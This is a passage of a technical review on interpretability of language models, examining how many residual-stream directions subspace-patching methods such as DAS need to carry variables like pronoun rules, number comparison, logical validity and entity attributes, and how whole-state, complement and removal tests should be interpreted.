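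Trinley and colleagues looked for the rules by training Boundless DAS on every second layer of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a patch as successful if the most probable of the three pronouns was the one the rule required, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, and 0.60 to 0.90 for the stereotype. These results show that the model's state contains subspaces that can switch the pronoun, but they don't provide a minimum rank, because Boundless DAS does not search for the narrowest subspace.

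A whole-state patch would be a poor standard for judging these subspaces, because it copies what the source text implies for all three rules, and in many of the pairs the rules give different pronouns. If the binding and recency rules give "she" and the stereotype rule gives "he", the whole-state patch can't score well on every rule. A subspace patch that does better than the whole-state patch on one rule has separated that rule from the others, but this is weak evidence about how many directions the rule needs.

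To check that the three subspaces were distinct, Trinley and colleagues tested each one, without further training, on three sets of pairs, each built to isolate one rule. The recency subspace of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.99 on the recency set and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same sets, so Trinley and colleagues conclude that they overlap. Similar scores are indirect evidence of overlap, and measuring the angles between the subspaces would test this more directly.

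They also predicted the models' pronoun probabilities from a weighted mixture of the three rules. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the prediction scored between 0.915 and 0.995 in ten models. These scores are less impressive given that binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. Leaving binding out of the mixture changed the score by at most 0.024. In Gemma-2-9B the change was only 0.001, although the binding subspace in that model had an accuracy of 1.00. Evidently, a subspace can give a researcher full control over the pronoun even when the rule it represents adds almost nothing to predictions of the model's behavior.

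The binding variable has more possible values when there are more people or objects to keep apart. Trinley and colleagues mention earlier work in which attention heads tracked entities by their position. They also mention a 2026 study in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position alone explains the behaviour poorly when a text contains many entities. If a model does bind by position, the variable has as many values as there are entities, so the $v-1$ limit is one direction for two people and six for seven. We could therefore learn little about longer lists from a rank measured on texts with two people.

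### Modes of behaviour

A mode of behaviour, such as reasoning at length before answering, affects every token the model writes. Zhu and colleagues found that overwriting eight directions per layer in Qwen3-8B removed 75% of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning.

Replacing all 4,096 directions at every layer, including the last, with the original model's values for the same tokens would make the trained model choose each token as the original does, apart from any change that training made to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Accuracy would fall to about 0.189, the original model's score, and the whole gain would disappear. Patching only eight directions lowered accuracy to 0.244, which is three quarters of the drop expected from replacing everything. The true share could be well above 75%, because the difference between 0.244 and 0.189 is only ten answers out of 180, or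 about 1.3 standard errors if the answers are independent.

The eight directions here are not directly comparable to the two in the number-comparison task, because the patches were applied differently. Hindupur and colleagues patched one position in one layer and let the rest of the network run without further intervention. Zhu and colleagues repeated the patch at several layers and for every token of the answer, so if a later layer restored part of the reasoning mode, the next patch could remove it again. A single patch with the same eight directions might have had a much smaller effect.

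### Large subspaces

The price task that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca in 2023 also requires comparing numbers, since the model must decide whether a price is above a lower bound. Boundless DAS assigned roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 directions to this variable. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in layer 15 carried much of the result of a comparison, and two directions in layer 14 carried both numbers.

Boundless DAS has no penalty for width, so its result does not show that the older model spread the comparison over a hundred times as many directions. The tasks also differ. A price range has two bounds, and whether the price is above the lower bound affects the output only in combination with the upper bound. To compare the models, a researcher would have to run DAS at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on Alpaca with the original price pairs.

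Other large counts come from a cutoff on singular values, which doesn't test how many of the directions the model's output depends on. For example, Tang and colleagues used such a cutoff to keep 68 to 73 directions for tasks inferred from examples.

Good evidence that a variable needs many directions would require a site where the whole-state patch works but small subspaces fail, even on the pairs used to train them and from several random starts. If they fail only on held-out pairs, the cause could be overfitting. Among the cases above, the attention outputs in Pythia 1B come closest, because one direction had less effect than the whole output even with familiar words. But Kumon and Yanaka tested that direction on a construction that was not in the training set and did not try rank two, so the number needed could still be small.

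### Comparing the results

The table puts the main results side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| variable | study, model and width | site | directions and method | effect | whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| filler or no filler | Kumon and Yanaka, Pythia 1B, 2,048 | each layer and token position | 1, DAS | did not generalise to new vocabulary | consistent across vocabularies |
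| answer correct or incorrect | Cho and colleagues, Qwen2-7B, 3,584 | last token, one layer | 1 to 32, DAS on stored states | AUC 0.909 at rank 1, 0.916 at best | – |
| two numbers to compare | Hindupur and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 3,584 | second number, layer 14 | 2, DAS and PCA | accuracy 0.810 and 0.948 | 0.825 and 0.985 |
| number to add | Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J, 4,096 | the number's token, best layer | 8, fitted helix | logit rises by 7.21 | rises by 8.34 |
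| pronoun that a rule calls for | Trinley and colleagues, six models | best layer | learned, Boundless DAS | accuracy 0.60 to 1.00 | – |
| reasoning mode | Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | several layers, every answer token | 8 per layer, from stored states | removes 75% of the gain | about 100%, by design |
| price above a bound | Wu and colleagues, Alpaca, 4,096 | one layer and position | about 200 to 400, Boundless DAS | enough to carry the variable | – |

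The column of directions is not a valid ranking of the concepts from simplest (truthfulness) to most complex (the price comparison), because each number depends on choices that differ from row to row.

The sufficient rank depends partly on the threshold. In the partial least squares sweep on Qwen2-7B, one direction gave 83% of the best gain over chance and two gave 96%, so the sufficient rank for truthfulness is one at a threshold of 80% and two at 95%. DAS found a single direction that meets both thresholds, so the rank depends on the method as much as on the threshold.

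Even within a single task, the number of directions needed can depend on where the patch is applied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a comparison of two numbers needs two directions at layer 14, where both numbers are still present, and about one at layer 15, where the model has largely computed the result. If two concepts are measured at different depths, moving both patches by a layer might reverse which one needs more directions.

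The number of directions needed depends on the pairs, because a subspace only has to carry what differs between base and source. If Hindupur and colleagues had changed only the second number, they could have reported that one direction, $v_2$, gives 0.79 of the right answers in layer 13, and had no reason to look for $v_1$. Pairs with more varied sentences require more directions, as with the filler direction that failed on new words.

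The effects are also in different units. An accuracy of 0.95, a logit increase of 7.21 and an AUC of 0.909 have no common scale, and three of the seven rows have no whole-state effect to divide by. A fair comparison of two concepts would use the same model, method, score and threshold for both, sweep several layers, and use pairs that vary equally in everything except the concept. Both concepts would also need the same number of values, since a variable with two values can be expected to need fewer directions than one with a hundred, however the model represents them.

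## Does a small rank in a late layer describe the variable or the answer?

The last layers of a model convert the results of earlier layers into a choice of the next token. A choice between two tokens depends on about one direction of the residual stream. A patch along this direction switches the answer regardless of which variable determined it, so a rank of one near the output is weak evidence that the model encodes the variable compactly.

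### Two output vectors

The unembedding matrix contains one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out the final normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the readout $h$, so the logit difference is

$$z = u_{\text{are}}^{\top}h - u_{\text{is}}^{\top}h = (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})^{\top}h$$

In a three-dimensional example with $u_{\text{are}} = (4, 3, 1)$ and $u_{\text{is}} = (1, -1, 1)$, the difference $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$ is $(3, 4, 0)$. If the base state is $(0, -1, 2)$ and the source state is $(0, 1, -3)$, then $z$ is −4 in the base run and +4 in the source run.

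The difference of the output vectors, scaled to length one, is $p = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. The two states differ along $p$ by 1.6, so the patch adds $(0.96,\ 1.28,\ 0)$ and gives the state $(0.96,\ 0.28,\ 2)$. Its logit difference is $3 \cdot 0.96 + 4 \cdot 0.28 = 4$, the same as in the source run. The patch leaves the third coordinate at its base value, although that coordinate accounts for 86% of the squared difference between the two states.

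The calculation does not depend on why the source run favours "are". The direction is $p$ and the recovery is 1 whether the subject is plural or the prompt contains an instruction to write "are".

The final normalisation changes this only slightly. In many current models, including Qwen3, it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and divides the state by its root mean square. The weights change which direction matters. The division can change the size of $z$ but not its sign, so a single direction still determines which of the two answers scores higher. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that in tasks with two answers, the gradients of $z$ taken at the readout have almost the same direction for all pairs. They also note that a measurement there can't show where the network computes the variable, because every effect on the output passes through the readout.

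With more than two possible answers, the limit on the rank is one less than the number of answers, however many values the variable has. When models had to choose among twenty names, no single direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at the readout reached the total effect in any of the models.

### The minimal viable subspace

Kean and Boix-Adsera report some of the smallest ranks for an abstract ability, and their experiments cover most of the depth of two models. Kean and other colleagues had earlier described a network in the human brain that specialises in abstract formal reasoning and is distinct from the language network. Kean and Boix-Adsera wanted to know whether language models have something similar.

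Their method looks for the minimal viable subspace, the subspace of lowest rank at a layer that preserves performance on a task when the experiment averages out everything else. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply the retention formula from the first section, with a reference mean from text that appears in none of the tasks, and train $P$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_P) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p_P(t)}$$

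where $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token $t$ at the end of prompt $x$, and $p_P$ is the distribution when only the subspace remains. The divergence is zero if the two are identical.

Unlike DAS, this search needs no causal model or correct answers, because it only rewards preserving the model's output. But the objective doesn't refer to inference either, so a subspace that holds only the model's final choice can reach as low a loss as one that holds the steps leading to it. A search for the smallest rank will favour the subspace that holds only the final choice.

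Kean and Boix-Adsera ran the search at several ranks and 15 depths in both Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers, width 3,840). Both models answered without writing out any reasoning. Each search took 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step. It started inside the 2,048 directions of greatest variance because it got stuck at most layers when started from ordinary random directions.

The task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a rule and a second premise. With the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", there are four forms:

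| second premise | conclusion | correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| the desk is cool | it is pink | 1 (valid) |
| the desk is not cool | it is not pink | 2 (invalid) |
| the desk is pink | it is cool | 2 (invalid) |
| the desk is not pink | it is not cool | 1 (valid) |

An argument's validity depends on which half of the rule the second premise concerns and whether it affirms or denies that half. Neither feature alone predicts the answer. Half of the rules have a negated second half ("then it is not pink"), in equal numbers for valid and invalid arguments, so a negation in the rule doesn't predict the answer either. The dataset has 10,720 arguments, built from 14 templates, 48 contents and two vocabularies, one of them made of nonwords. The three held-out sets contain new content, templates not used in the search, and nonwords.

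### Rank and depth

The smallest sufficient rank fell sharply with depth in both models and reached two in the middle layers. A subspace retained at an early layer must keep different words distinct, including words that did not occur during the search, because later layers still have to compare the words of the second premise with those of the rule. After that comparison, the subspace only needs to carry whether the argument is valid. The falling rank therefore reflects how much of the task the model has already done by each layer. The subspaces at layers 5 and 22 carry different information, so the difference in rank does not show that the model encodes logic more compactly at layer 22.

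The rank may have fallen in Qwen3-8B partly because the search has trouble with that model's very large coordinates, but it also fell in Gemma-4-12B, which has no such coordinates.

Kean and Boix-Adsera also trained linear probes to identify which half of the rule the second premise concerns, whether it affirms or denies that half, and whether the argument is valid. The probes reached near-perfect accuracy by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B. The small subspaces they examine most closely are at layers 22 and 21, respectively, around the depth where probes can first detect validity.

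### The case for specialised machinery

At those two layers, Kean and Boix-Adsera retained and removed a subspace of rank two in Qwen3-8B and of rank one in Gemma-4-12B. The accuracies are averages over the two models:

| | three held-out sets of arguments | factual questions, word recall, Stroop task, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| intact model | 0.97 to 0.99 | well above chance |
| only the subspace retained | 0.96 to 0.99 | at or below chance |
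| only the subspace removed | 0.50 to 0.51 | unchanged |

In the Stroop task, the model has to name the ink colour of a colour word, such as "red" printed in green. The same contrast appeared when the models continued an encyclopaedia passage. Removal hardly changed their next-token distributions, but retention changed them a great deal.

These results are strong evidence that the subspace carries something specific to logic. The removal experiment reused the subspace from the retention search, which did not reward choosing a subspace whose removal would damage logic or spare other tasks. Removal also leaves most of the information about the premises in the complement, yet the layers after the intervention, more than a third of Qwen's and more than half of Gemma's, did not recompute the answer. The results on nonwords rule out that the subspace carries only how plausible a conclusion sounds,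 and those on unseen templates rule out that it depends on one wording.

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have a localisable core machinery for logic, similar to the brain's. That conclusion depends on what the one or two directions contain.

### Controls for the answer format

In the last layer Kean and Boix-Adsera tested, the subspace contains the answer. Removing the two logic directions from that layer of Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy to 0% on factual questions with the answer labels 1 and 2, but had no effect on the same questions with the labels A and B. Without the intervention, accuracy was 80.5% and 79.9% on the two versions. Guessing between 1 and 2 would have given about 50%, so the model probably stopped writing either label (any other reply counted as wrong). Kean and Boix-Adsera describe this subspace as an output channel for 1 versus 2. In Gemma-4-12B, removal lowered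 accuracy with both kinds of label, and the difference between them was smaller than in Qwen.

The transition to an output channel is gradual. With only the rank-two logic subspace retained, Qwen could first tell English sentences from strings of nonsense words at layer 26 and recall words at layer 30. Neither task was in the search's training data.

The subspace behaves differently at layer 22. Factual questions, word recall and the Stroop task all use the labels 1 and 2, and all three survived its removal. The two directions therefore can't be carrying the choice between 1 and 2 for every task at that layer. Multiplication is weaker evidence for this because the model answers with the product itself, so removing a channel for 1 versus 2 wouldn't have affected it. But its survival shows that removing the subspace causes no general damage.

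The controls leave two gaps. First, Kean and Boix-Adsera changed the labels only for the factual questions. In the logic task, 1 always means "valid", so the subspace could represent "valid" or "write 1". It probably contains at least some information about the label, because retention replaces everything outside the subspace with an average, including the instruction to answer with 1 or 2. The later layers then have to produce a digit, rather than "yes" or "valid", from the one or two numbers that remain at each token position.

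The other gap is that a difference in timing could produce the same contrast even if the tasks share an output direction. Suppose the model writes its answers to all tasks along one direction, but writes validity at layer 20 and the recall answer at layer 28. Removing this direction at layer 22 would erase the logic answer but spare recall, because later layers would still write the recall answer. Keeping only this direction at layer 22 would preserve the logic answer but destroy the word list before the model has used it. The other tasks recovered at later depths, which is compatible with this explanation.

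A researcher could check the timing explanation by measuring how much the subspaces from layer 22 and from the last layers overlap, or by running the search on word recall and comparing the resulting subspace with the one for logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose extending the method to other tasks.

### Result or inference

Even if the subspace is independent of the labels and specific to logic, it could contain only the result of the inference. To see what one direction can hold, let $a = +1$ if the second premise concerns the first half of the rule and $-1$ if it concerns the second half, and let $s = +1$ if it affirms that half and $-1$ if it denies it. The argument is valid when $a \cdot s = 1$.

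| second premise | $a$ | $s$ | $a \cdot s$ | $a + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirms the first half | +1 | +1 | +1 (valid) | 2 |
| denies the first half | +1 | −1 | −1 (invalid) | 0 |
| affirms the second half | −1 | +1 | −1 (invalid) | 0 |
| denies the second half | −1 | −1 | +1 (valid) | −2 |

A single direction can carry either the finished result, $a \cdot s$, or an earlier stage, $a + s$. The sum puts the valid arguments at both ends of the direction and the invalid ones in the middle, so later layers would still have to measure the distance from the middle. Both codes have rank one, so the rank can't distinguish them, but a plot of the states along the direction can, because the product forms two groups and the sum forms three.

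Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted the states in rank-two subspaces from the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments. This would be impossible in a plane that held only $a$ and $s$, because the two valid forms would lie at opposite corners of a square. The Qwen subspace therefore contains the computed validity. In Gemma-4-12B, the states cluster by the four forms, so the plane may still contain the two features from which the model derives validity.

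For Qwen at least, "machinery" is probably too strong a word for these two directions, since the attention and feed-forward steps that derive the result come before layer 22. Directions that store only the results of logical inference would still be specialised. Kean and Boix-Adsera's multi-step deduction task, which asks whether a statement about invented categories is true, suggests a somewhat wider role, because retaining the directions and removing them both affected performance. But this task also uses the labels 1 and 2 for true and false, so the effect could come from shared inference or from a shared way of storing the judgement.

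A two-valued result along one direction can be an intermediate step rather than the final answer. In the three-number test of Hindupur and colleagues, at the second and third numbers the model stores whether that number is the largest so far, each time along a single direction in layer 15. It combines these results only at the last token.

### Designs that separate the variable from the answer

One option is to patch before the model can have computed the answer. If the text mentions the weekday before it asks the question, the state at the weekday's token can't contain the answer at any layer, because tokens can't attend to later positions. At the last token, the researcher has to patch at a layer well before the output. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which studies how learned prefixes change a model's judgement of syllogisms, leaves out the final layer because patching the answer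 token there is close to copying the logits.

Comparing patches at the variable with patches at the answer position is more informative than using either alone. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a model can ask for help in exchange for a stated loss of score. The experiments patch the number giving that loss and the last token of the prompt separately, and they use both orders of the option labels. Averaging over the two orders tends to cancel an effect that only favours one label.

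A researcher can also test a subspace on several questions that depend on the same variable. For example, one could find a subspace for grammatical number using pairs of sentences that call for "is" or "are", then patch it in sentences that continue with "himself" or "themselves". The patch should change both kinds of answer if the subspace holds the subject's number, but only the verb if it holds the difference between the output vectors of "are" and "is". If the new question has entirely different answers, a patch that carries an answer may produce a word that doesn't fit the question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies this idea to whole states, copying them from questions about the sentiment of a sentence into exam questions. After a patch in an early layer, the model still chose one of the exam options. A late patch was expected to produce a sentiment label.

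A third design changes which answer stands for which value. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) did this for four-option questions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained probes to identify the correct option from the residual stream, then randomly reassigned the option letters while keeping the option texts in order. Right after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes still identified the position of the correct option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, they identified the new letter but no longer the position. The models appear to choose an option first and look up its letter later. Probes show only what can be read from the residual stream, but Wong and colleagues also patched it along the probe directions and report that the results support the same two stages.

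Qwen3-8B is also one of the models in the logic study, which makes it somewhat more plausible that its subspace at layer 22 holds validity rather than the digit. A patch between logic prompts with opposite labels would test this directly. In the source prompt, 1 means "valid" and the argument is valid, so the answer is 1. In the base prompt, 1 means "invalid":

| base argument | base answer | answer if the patch carries validity | answer if the patch carries the digit |
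|---|---|---|---|
| invalid | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| valid | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The test requires a patch. Retention would delete the instruction that explains the labels.

It also helps to measure the answer's own direction for comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds vectors to the residual stream at the last prompt position to test whether a model's answer depends on information the model represents. One of these vectors, used as a positive control, is the decision direction, along which the model's own answers vary. If a direction thought to represent the variable is nearly parallel to the decision direction, we can learn little about the variable from the first direction's effect on the answer.

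None of these comparisons separates the result of an inference from the steps before it. A researcher can separate them with pairs in which base and source have the same answer, but copying one variable from source to base should change that answer, as in the price questions of Wu and colleagues. Suppose the source premise affirms the first half of the rule and the base premise denies the second half, so both arguments are valid. Copying only $a$ from the source gives a premise that denies the first half, which makes the argument invalid. Copying validity or the digit would leave the answer unchanged, so if patching a few directions makes the model answer "invalid" on such pairs, those directions carry a step of the inference.

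## What does it mean when a few directions match the whole residual stream?

In the number-comparison task, copying two directions had almost the same effect as copying the whole state. This shows only that copying the other directions as well makes little net difference on the tested pairs. Those directions may still have something to do with the variable.

### How the effects add up

Let $z(h)$ be the logit difference when the state at the patched site is $h$ and everything else comes from the base text. A small change to the state changes $z$ by the dot product of that change with $w$, the gradient of $z$ at $h_b$. Write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference between the runs. It splits into a part inside the subspace and a part in the complement, so

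$$\underbrace{w^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{whole state}} \;=\; \underbrace{w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{subspace}} \;+\; \underbrace{w^{\top}(I-PP^{\top})\Delta}_{\text{complement}}$$

To first order, the effects of patching the subspace and the complement separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If patching the subspace has the same effect as patching the whole state, then patching the complement has zero effect in this approximation. The simplest explanations are that the two runs don't differ in the complement, or that later layers ignore the differences there. The complement can also contain differences that affect the output individually but whose effects cancel.

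Take $w = (1, 1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, 2, -2)$. Copying the first coordinate raises $z$ by 3, and so does copying all three. The second and third coordinates have effects of +2 and −2, each two thirds as large as the first, but a rank-one match would not reveal them because they cancel.

Cancellation can also happen across pairs. If the complement raises $z$ by 2 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, patching the subspace and patching the whole state have the same average effect, even though their effects differ on every pair. Comparing the two patches pair by pair reveals the cancellation.

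The match also applies to only one site. In the film review described earlier, a subspace that matches the whole state at the verb captures what the verb's position contributes, but the adjective's position still holds its own copy of the sentiment.

The gradient at the base state can be a poor guide to the effect of large changes in a real network. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to select the connections between model components that matter for a task. They then measured how far the model's behaviour with only those connections was from its normal behaviour. For one task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the distance was 0.15 with gradients from a single point and 0.02 with gradients averaged over five steps between the two inputs, compared with 0.72 for random connections.

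An exact version of the identity needs no gradient:

$$z(h_s) - z(h_b) = \big[z(h_b + PP^{\top}\Delta) - z(h_b)\big] + \big[z(h_s) - z(h_b + PP^{\top}\Delta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the subspace patch. The second is the effect of patching the complement after the subspace, and this is what a match sets to zero. An ordinary complement patch measures something else, which is the effect of the complement while the subspace still has its base values. The two can differ if the parts interact. In these invented cases, the whole-state patch always raises $z$ by 8:

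| how the state carries the variable | subspace alone | complement alone | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| only in the subspace | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| one copy in each part, either of which is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| half in each part, with both halves required | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The subspace matches the whole state in the first two rows, but the complement lacks the variable only in the first. Patching the complement separately is therefore worthwhile even after finding a match.

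### Tasks inferred from examples

Tang and colleagues ran all three patches in their study of tasks that a model infers from examples. Llama-3-8B answered 40.0% of queries correctly without examples (the base run) and 66.0% with twelve examples (the source run). Patching the whole state at the query token in layer 30 raised accuracy to 65.5%. Patching a subspace of 73 of the 4,096 directions raised it to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap between the base and source runs. Patching the other 4,023 directions left accuracy at 40.0%.

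They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and with a translation task. In the translation task, the prompt pairs English words with French or Spanish ones, and the model has to infer the language. The table shows the share of the accuracy gap that each patch restored:

| | relations, Llama-3-8B | relations, Qwen2.5-7B | translation, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| size of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
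| whole state | 98.1% | 100% | 72.0% |
| subspace | 78.8% | 83.7% | 40.5% |
| complement | 0% | −47% | 1.0% |
| subspace plus complement | 79% | 37% | 42% |

If the first-order identity held for accuracy, the last row would equal the row for the whole state. Instead, it is 19, 63 and 31 percentage points lower.

One possible explanation is that the two parts interact. For example, the complement might help only once the subspace identifies the right task. But the effects on accuracy can fail to add up even when the effects on the logits do. Suppose that in the base run the right answer trails the strongest wrong one by 3 logits. Patching the subspace alone improves this margin by 2.5 logits and patching the complement alone improves it by 1, so the answer stays wrong in both cases. Patching the whole state improves it by 3.5 and makes the answer right. The complement patch alone therefore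 has no effect on accuracy for this query, although it accounts for more than a quarter of the whole-state patch's effect on the margin.

Whichever explanation is right, the complement has some effect in Llama. Copying it along with the subspace raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5%, so it must have helped on at least 5% of the queries. The accuracies for the relation tasks are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test set of 200 prompts, so the five-point gain may amount to only ten prompts.

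In Qwen, patching the complement alone lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%, but adding it to the subspace patch raised accuracy from 53.0% to 57.0%. Tang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the complement carries no useful task information in this setting. The complement's effect may instead depend on what the subspace contains. Patching it might also hurt on queries that the base run gets right and help on others. Measuring the change in the logits for each query would distinguish these explanations, which accuracy can't do.

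In another of their experiments, the complement had a larger effect. They took the change that the examples make to Llama's state, split it into the subspace part and the complement, and added each separately to a run without examples. With twelve examples, the complement alone gave 58% accuracy, the subspace about 66%, and the full prompt 75%. If accuracy without examples was again about 40%, the complement added 18 points and the subspace 26, while the full prompt added 35. The two separate gains sum to 44 points, more than the full prompt's gain, as can happen when both parts contain some of the same information.

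The choice of base run may explain why the complement gained 18 points in one experiment and none in the other. Tang and colleagues describe the main experiment's base run as a prompt with shuffled labels in one place and as a prompt without examples in another. Examples with shuffled labels would already show the model the answer format, so the complement would have less to add. Consistent with this, they found that states grouped by prompt format in the complement but not in the subspace.

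Controls of equal rank show that the subspace is specific to the task, though it doesn't hold everything. When Tang and colleagues overwrote the subspace with values from a different relation, the model followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace, 3.3% with a subspace from unrelated relations, and 2.5% with no patch.

They also added noise to the state and found that it did more damage inside the subspace than in the complement. At about twice the size of the state itself, noise in the subspace reduced accuracy to little more than 20%, while the same amount in the complement left it at roughly two thirds. They conclude that the subspace is a bottleneck. To first order, though, noise of a fixed size measures the average sensitivity per direction:

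$$\text{variance of the effect} = \text{(size of the noise)}^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_{\text{part}} \rVert^2}{\text{number of directions in the part}}$$

where $w_{\text{part}}$ is the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace or the complement. The complement has 55 times as many directions. Even if the average direction in the subspace has ten times the squared sensitivity, the complement still has most of the total.

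### Pairs that differ in more than the variable

As the pronoun task showed, patching the whole residual stream copies every difference between the two texts, so it is a fair standard for a subspace only if the variable being studied is the only difference between the texts.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether patching a subspace changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the subspace's part of the residual stream at the last token of "Paris" is replaced with the corresponding part for "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". If the subspace holds only the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but the same patch should leave the answer to "People in Paris speak" as "French". The score averages how often the target attribute changes as it should and how often the other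 attributes stay the same. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations.

A patch that does nothing scores about 50%, because it never changes the target and leaves everything else intact. A patch that always copies all attributes also scores about 50%. In Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, replacing the whole state scored 40.5% on entities that played no part in training. DAS scored 56.5%. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues trained to keep the other attributes fixed as well as to change the target, scored 60.1%. The effect of the extra training is clearest for cities:

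| cities not used in training | target attribute changes | other attributes stay |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| multi-task DAS | 57.1% | 89.8% |

Ordinary DAS is not trained to avoid directions that also encode the language or the time zone. Some attributes remained hard to separate even with the additional training, especially country from language and latitude from longitude. The model may not have separate subspaces for the attributes in each pair.

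On this kind of test, Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally changed the target more often but left the other attributes intact less often. As the rank approaches the full width, the score must therefore fall back to that of the whole state. The rank with the highest score is a compromise between the two aims, so it doesn't show how few directions can carry the attribute. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 directions scored best. Continent has only six values, which gives a limit of five directions, but the smallest rank they tried was 32.

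Mueller and colleagues included part of this benchmark in their own and applied it to newer models. Half of their base prompts ask about the patched attribute, and half ask about a different one. They also built multiple-choice questions in which the model has to find the right option and then give its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source prompt labels its options K, P, T and W and the second is right. Copying only the position from the source prompt should give "B", the base prompt's second letter, while copying the answer letter should give "P".

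These are the interchange accuracies in Llama-3.1-8B, each at its best layer:

| variable | whole state | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| continent of a city | 62% | 83% |
| country | 53% | 64% |
| language | 57% | 70% |
| position of the right option | 68% | 91% |
| letter of the right option | 100% | 100% |

For the three city attributes, patching the whole state scores little better than the 50% expected from copying everything or nothing. It is guaranteed a perfect score on the letter because patching the whole state at the last token of the last layer copies the source answer. It does worse at most other sites, averaging 77% across layers, compared with 94% for DAS.

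A whole-state patch can still isolate a variable if the site contains little else. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, such a patch reached 99% for the position of the correct option at its best layer. Its failures elsewhere therefore come from what else those particular states contain.

None of the DAS results in the table gives a minimum rank. Mueller and colleagues fixed the rank at 16 for the position, which has four values, at half the residual stream's dimension for the letter, and at an eighth of it for the city attributes.

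Pairs of texts that differ as little as possible have the opposite weakness, as their addition task shows. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the model has to carry a one. Copying "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. When they used pairs that differed only in the carry, DAS appeared to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers of Llama. But in those pairs, the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry. The effect disappeared with randomly chosen pairs, so they concluded that the subspace probably held the tens digit. With minimal pairs, then, a subspace can match the whole-state patch while carrying the wrong variable, but varying other things between the two texts makes that patch a poor standard.

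### Sufficient and needed

A successful patch shows that changing a subspace is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs the subspace to give its normal answer. A subspace can be sufficient but unnecessary even when its contribution and the complement's simply add. Suppose that in "The author near the senators", the subspace contributes −3 to the logit difference between the plural and singular verbs and the complement contributes −1, for a total of −4. In the plural sentence, the contributions are +3 and +1. Patching the subspace from the plural sentence into the singular one changes the total to +2, so the model switches to the plural verb. Removing the subspace sets its contribution to the average, 0, which leaves a total of −1, so the model still prefers the singular verb.

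| intervention on the singular sentence | subspace | complement | $z$ | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −1 | −4 | is |
| patch the subspace | +3 | −1 | +2 | are |
| patch the complement | −3 | +1 | −2 | is |
| remove the subspace | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |

The subspace has the same effect on the answers as the whole state, and the complement has none. Yet removing the subspace does not change the answers, because what remains still favours the right verb. The logic directions in Qwen3-8B passed both kinds of test, but in general a researcher has to run the removal test separately.

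In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a variable that a probe can read but whose removal has little effect. They trained small transformers (two layers, width 64) on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The distance between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree of nested pairs. A probe could partly recover this distance from the final state (correlation 0.35).

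They removed the probe's directions from the final state and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions:

| directions removed, of 64 | loss with the probe's directions | loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions was a weak control in the larger models discussed earlier, but it does serious damage here. Eight random directions contain on average an eighth of the squared length of a 64-dimensional state, compared with 0.2% at a width of 4,096. Removing them probably removes part of what the model uses to tell the 20 bracket types apart. As in Nadaf's experiment, the two interventions remove the same number of directions but not the same share of the state, so removing the probe's directions may do less harm partly because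 they contain less of the state.

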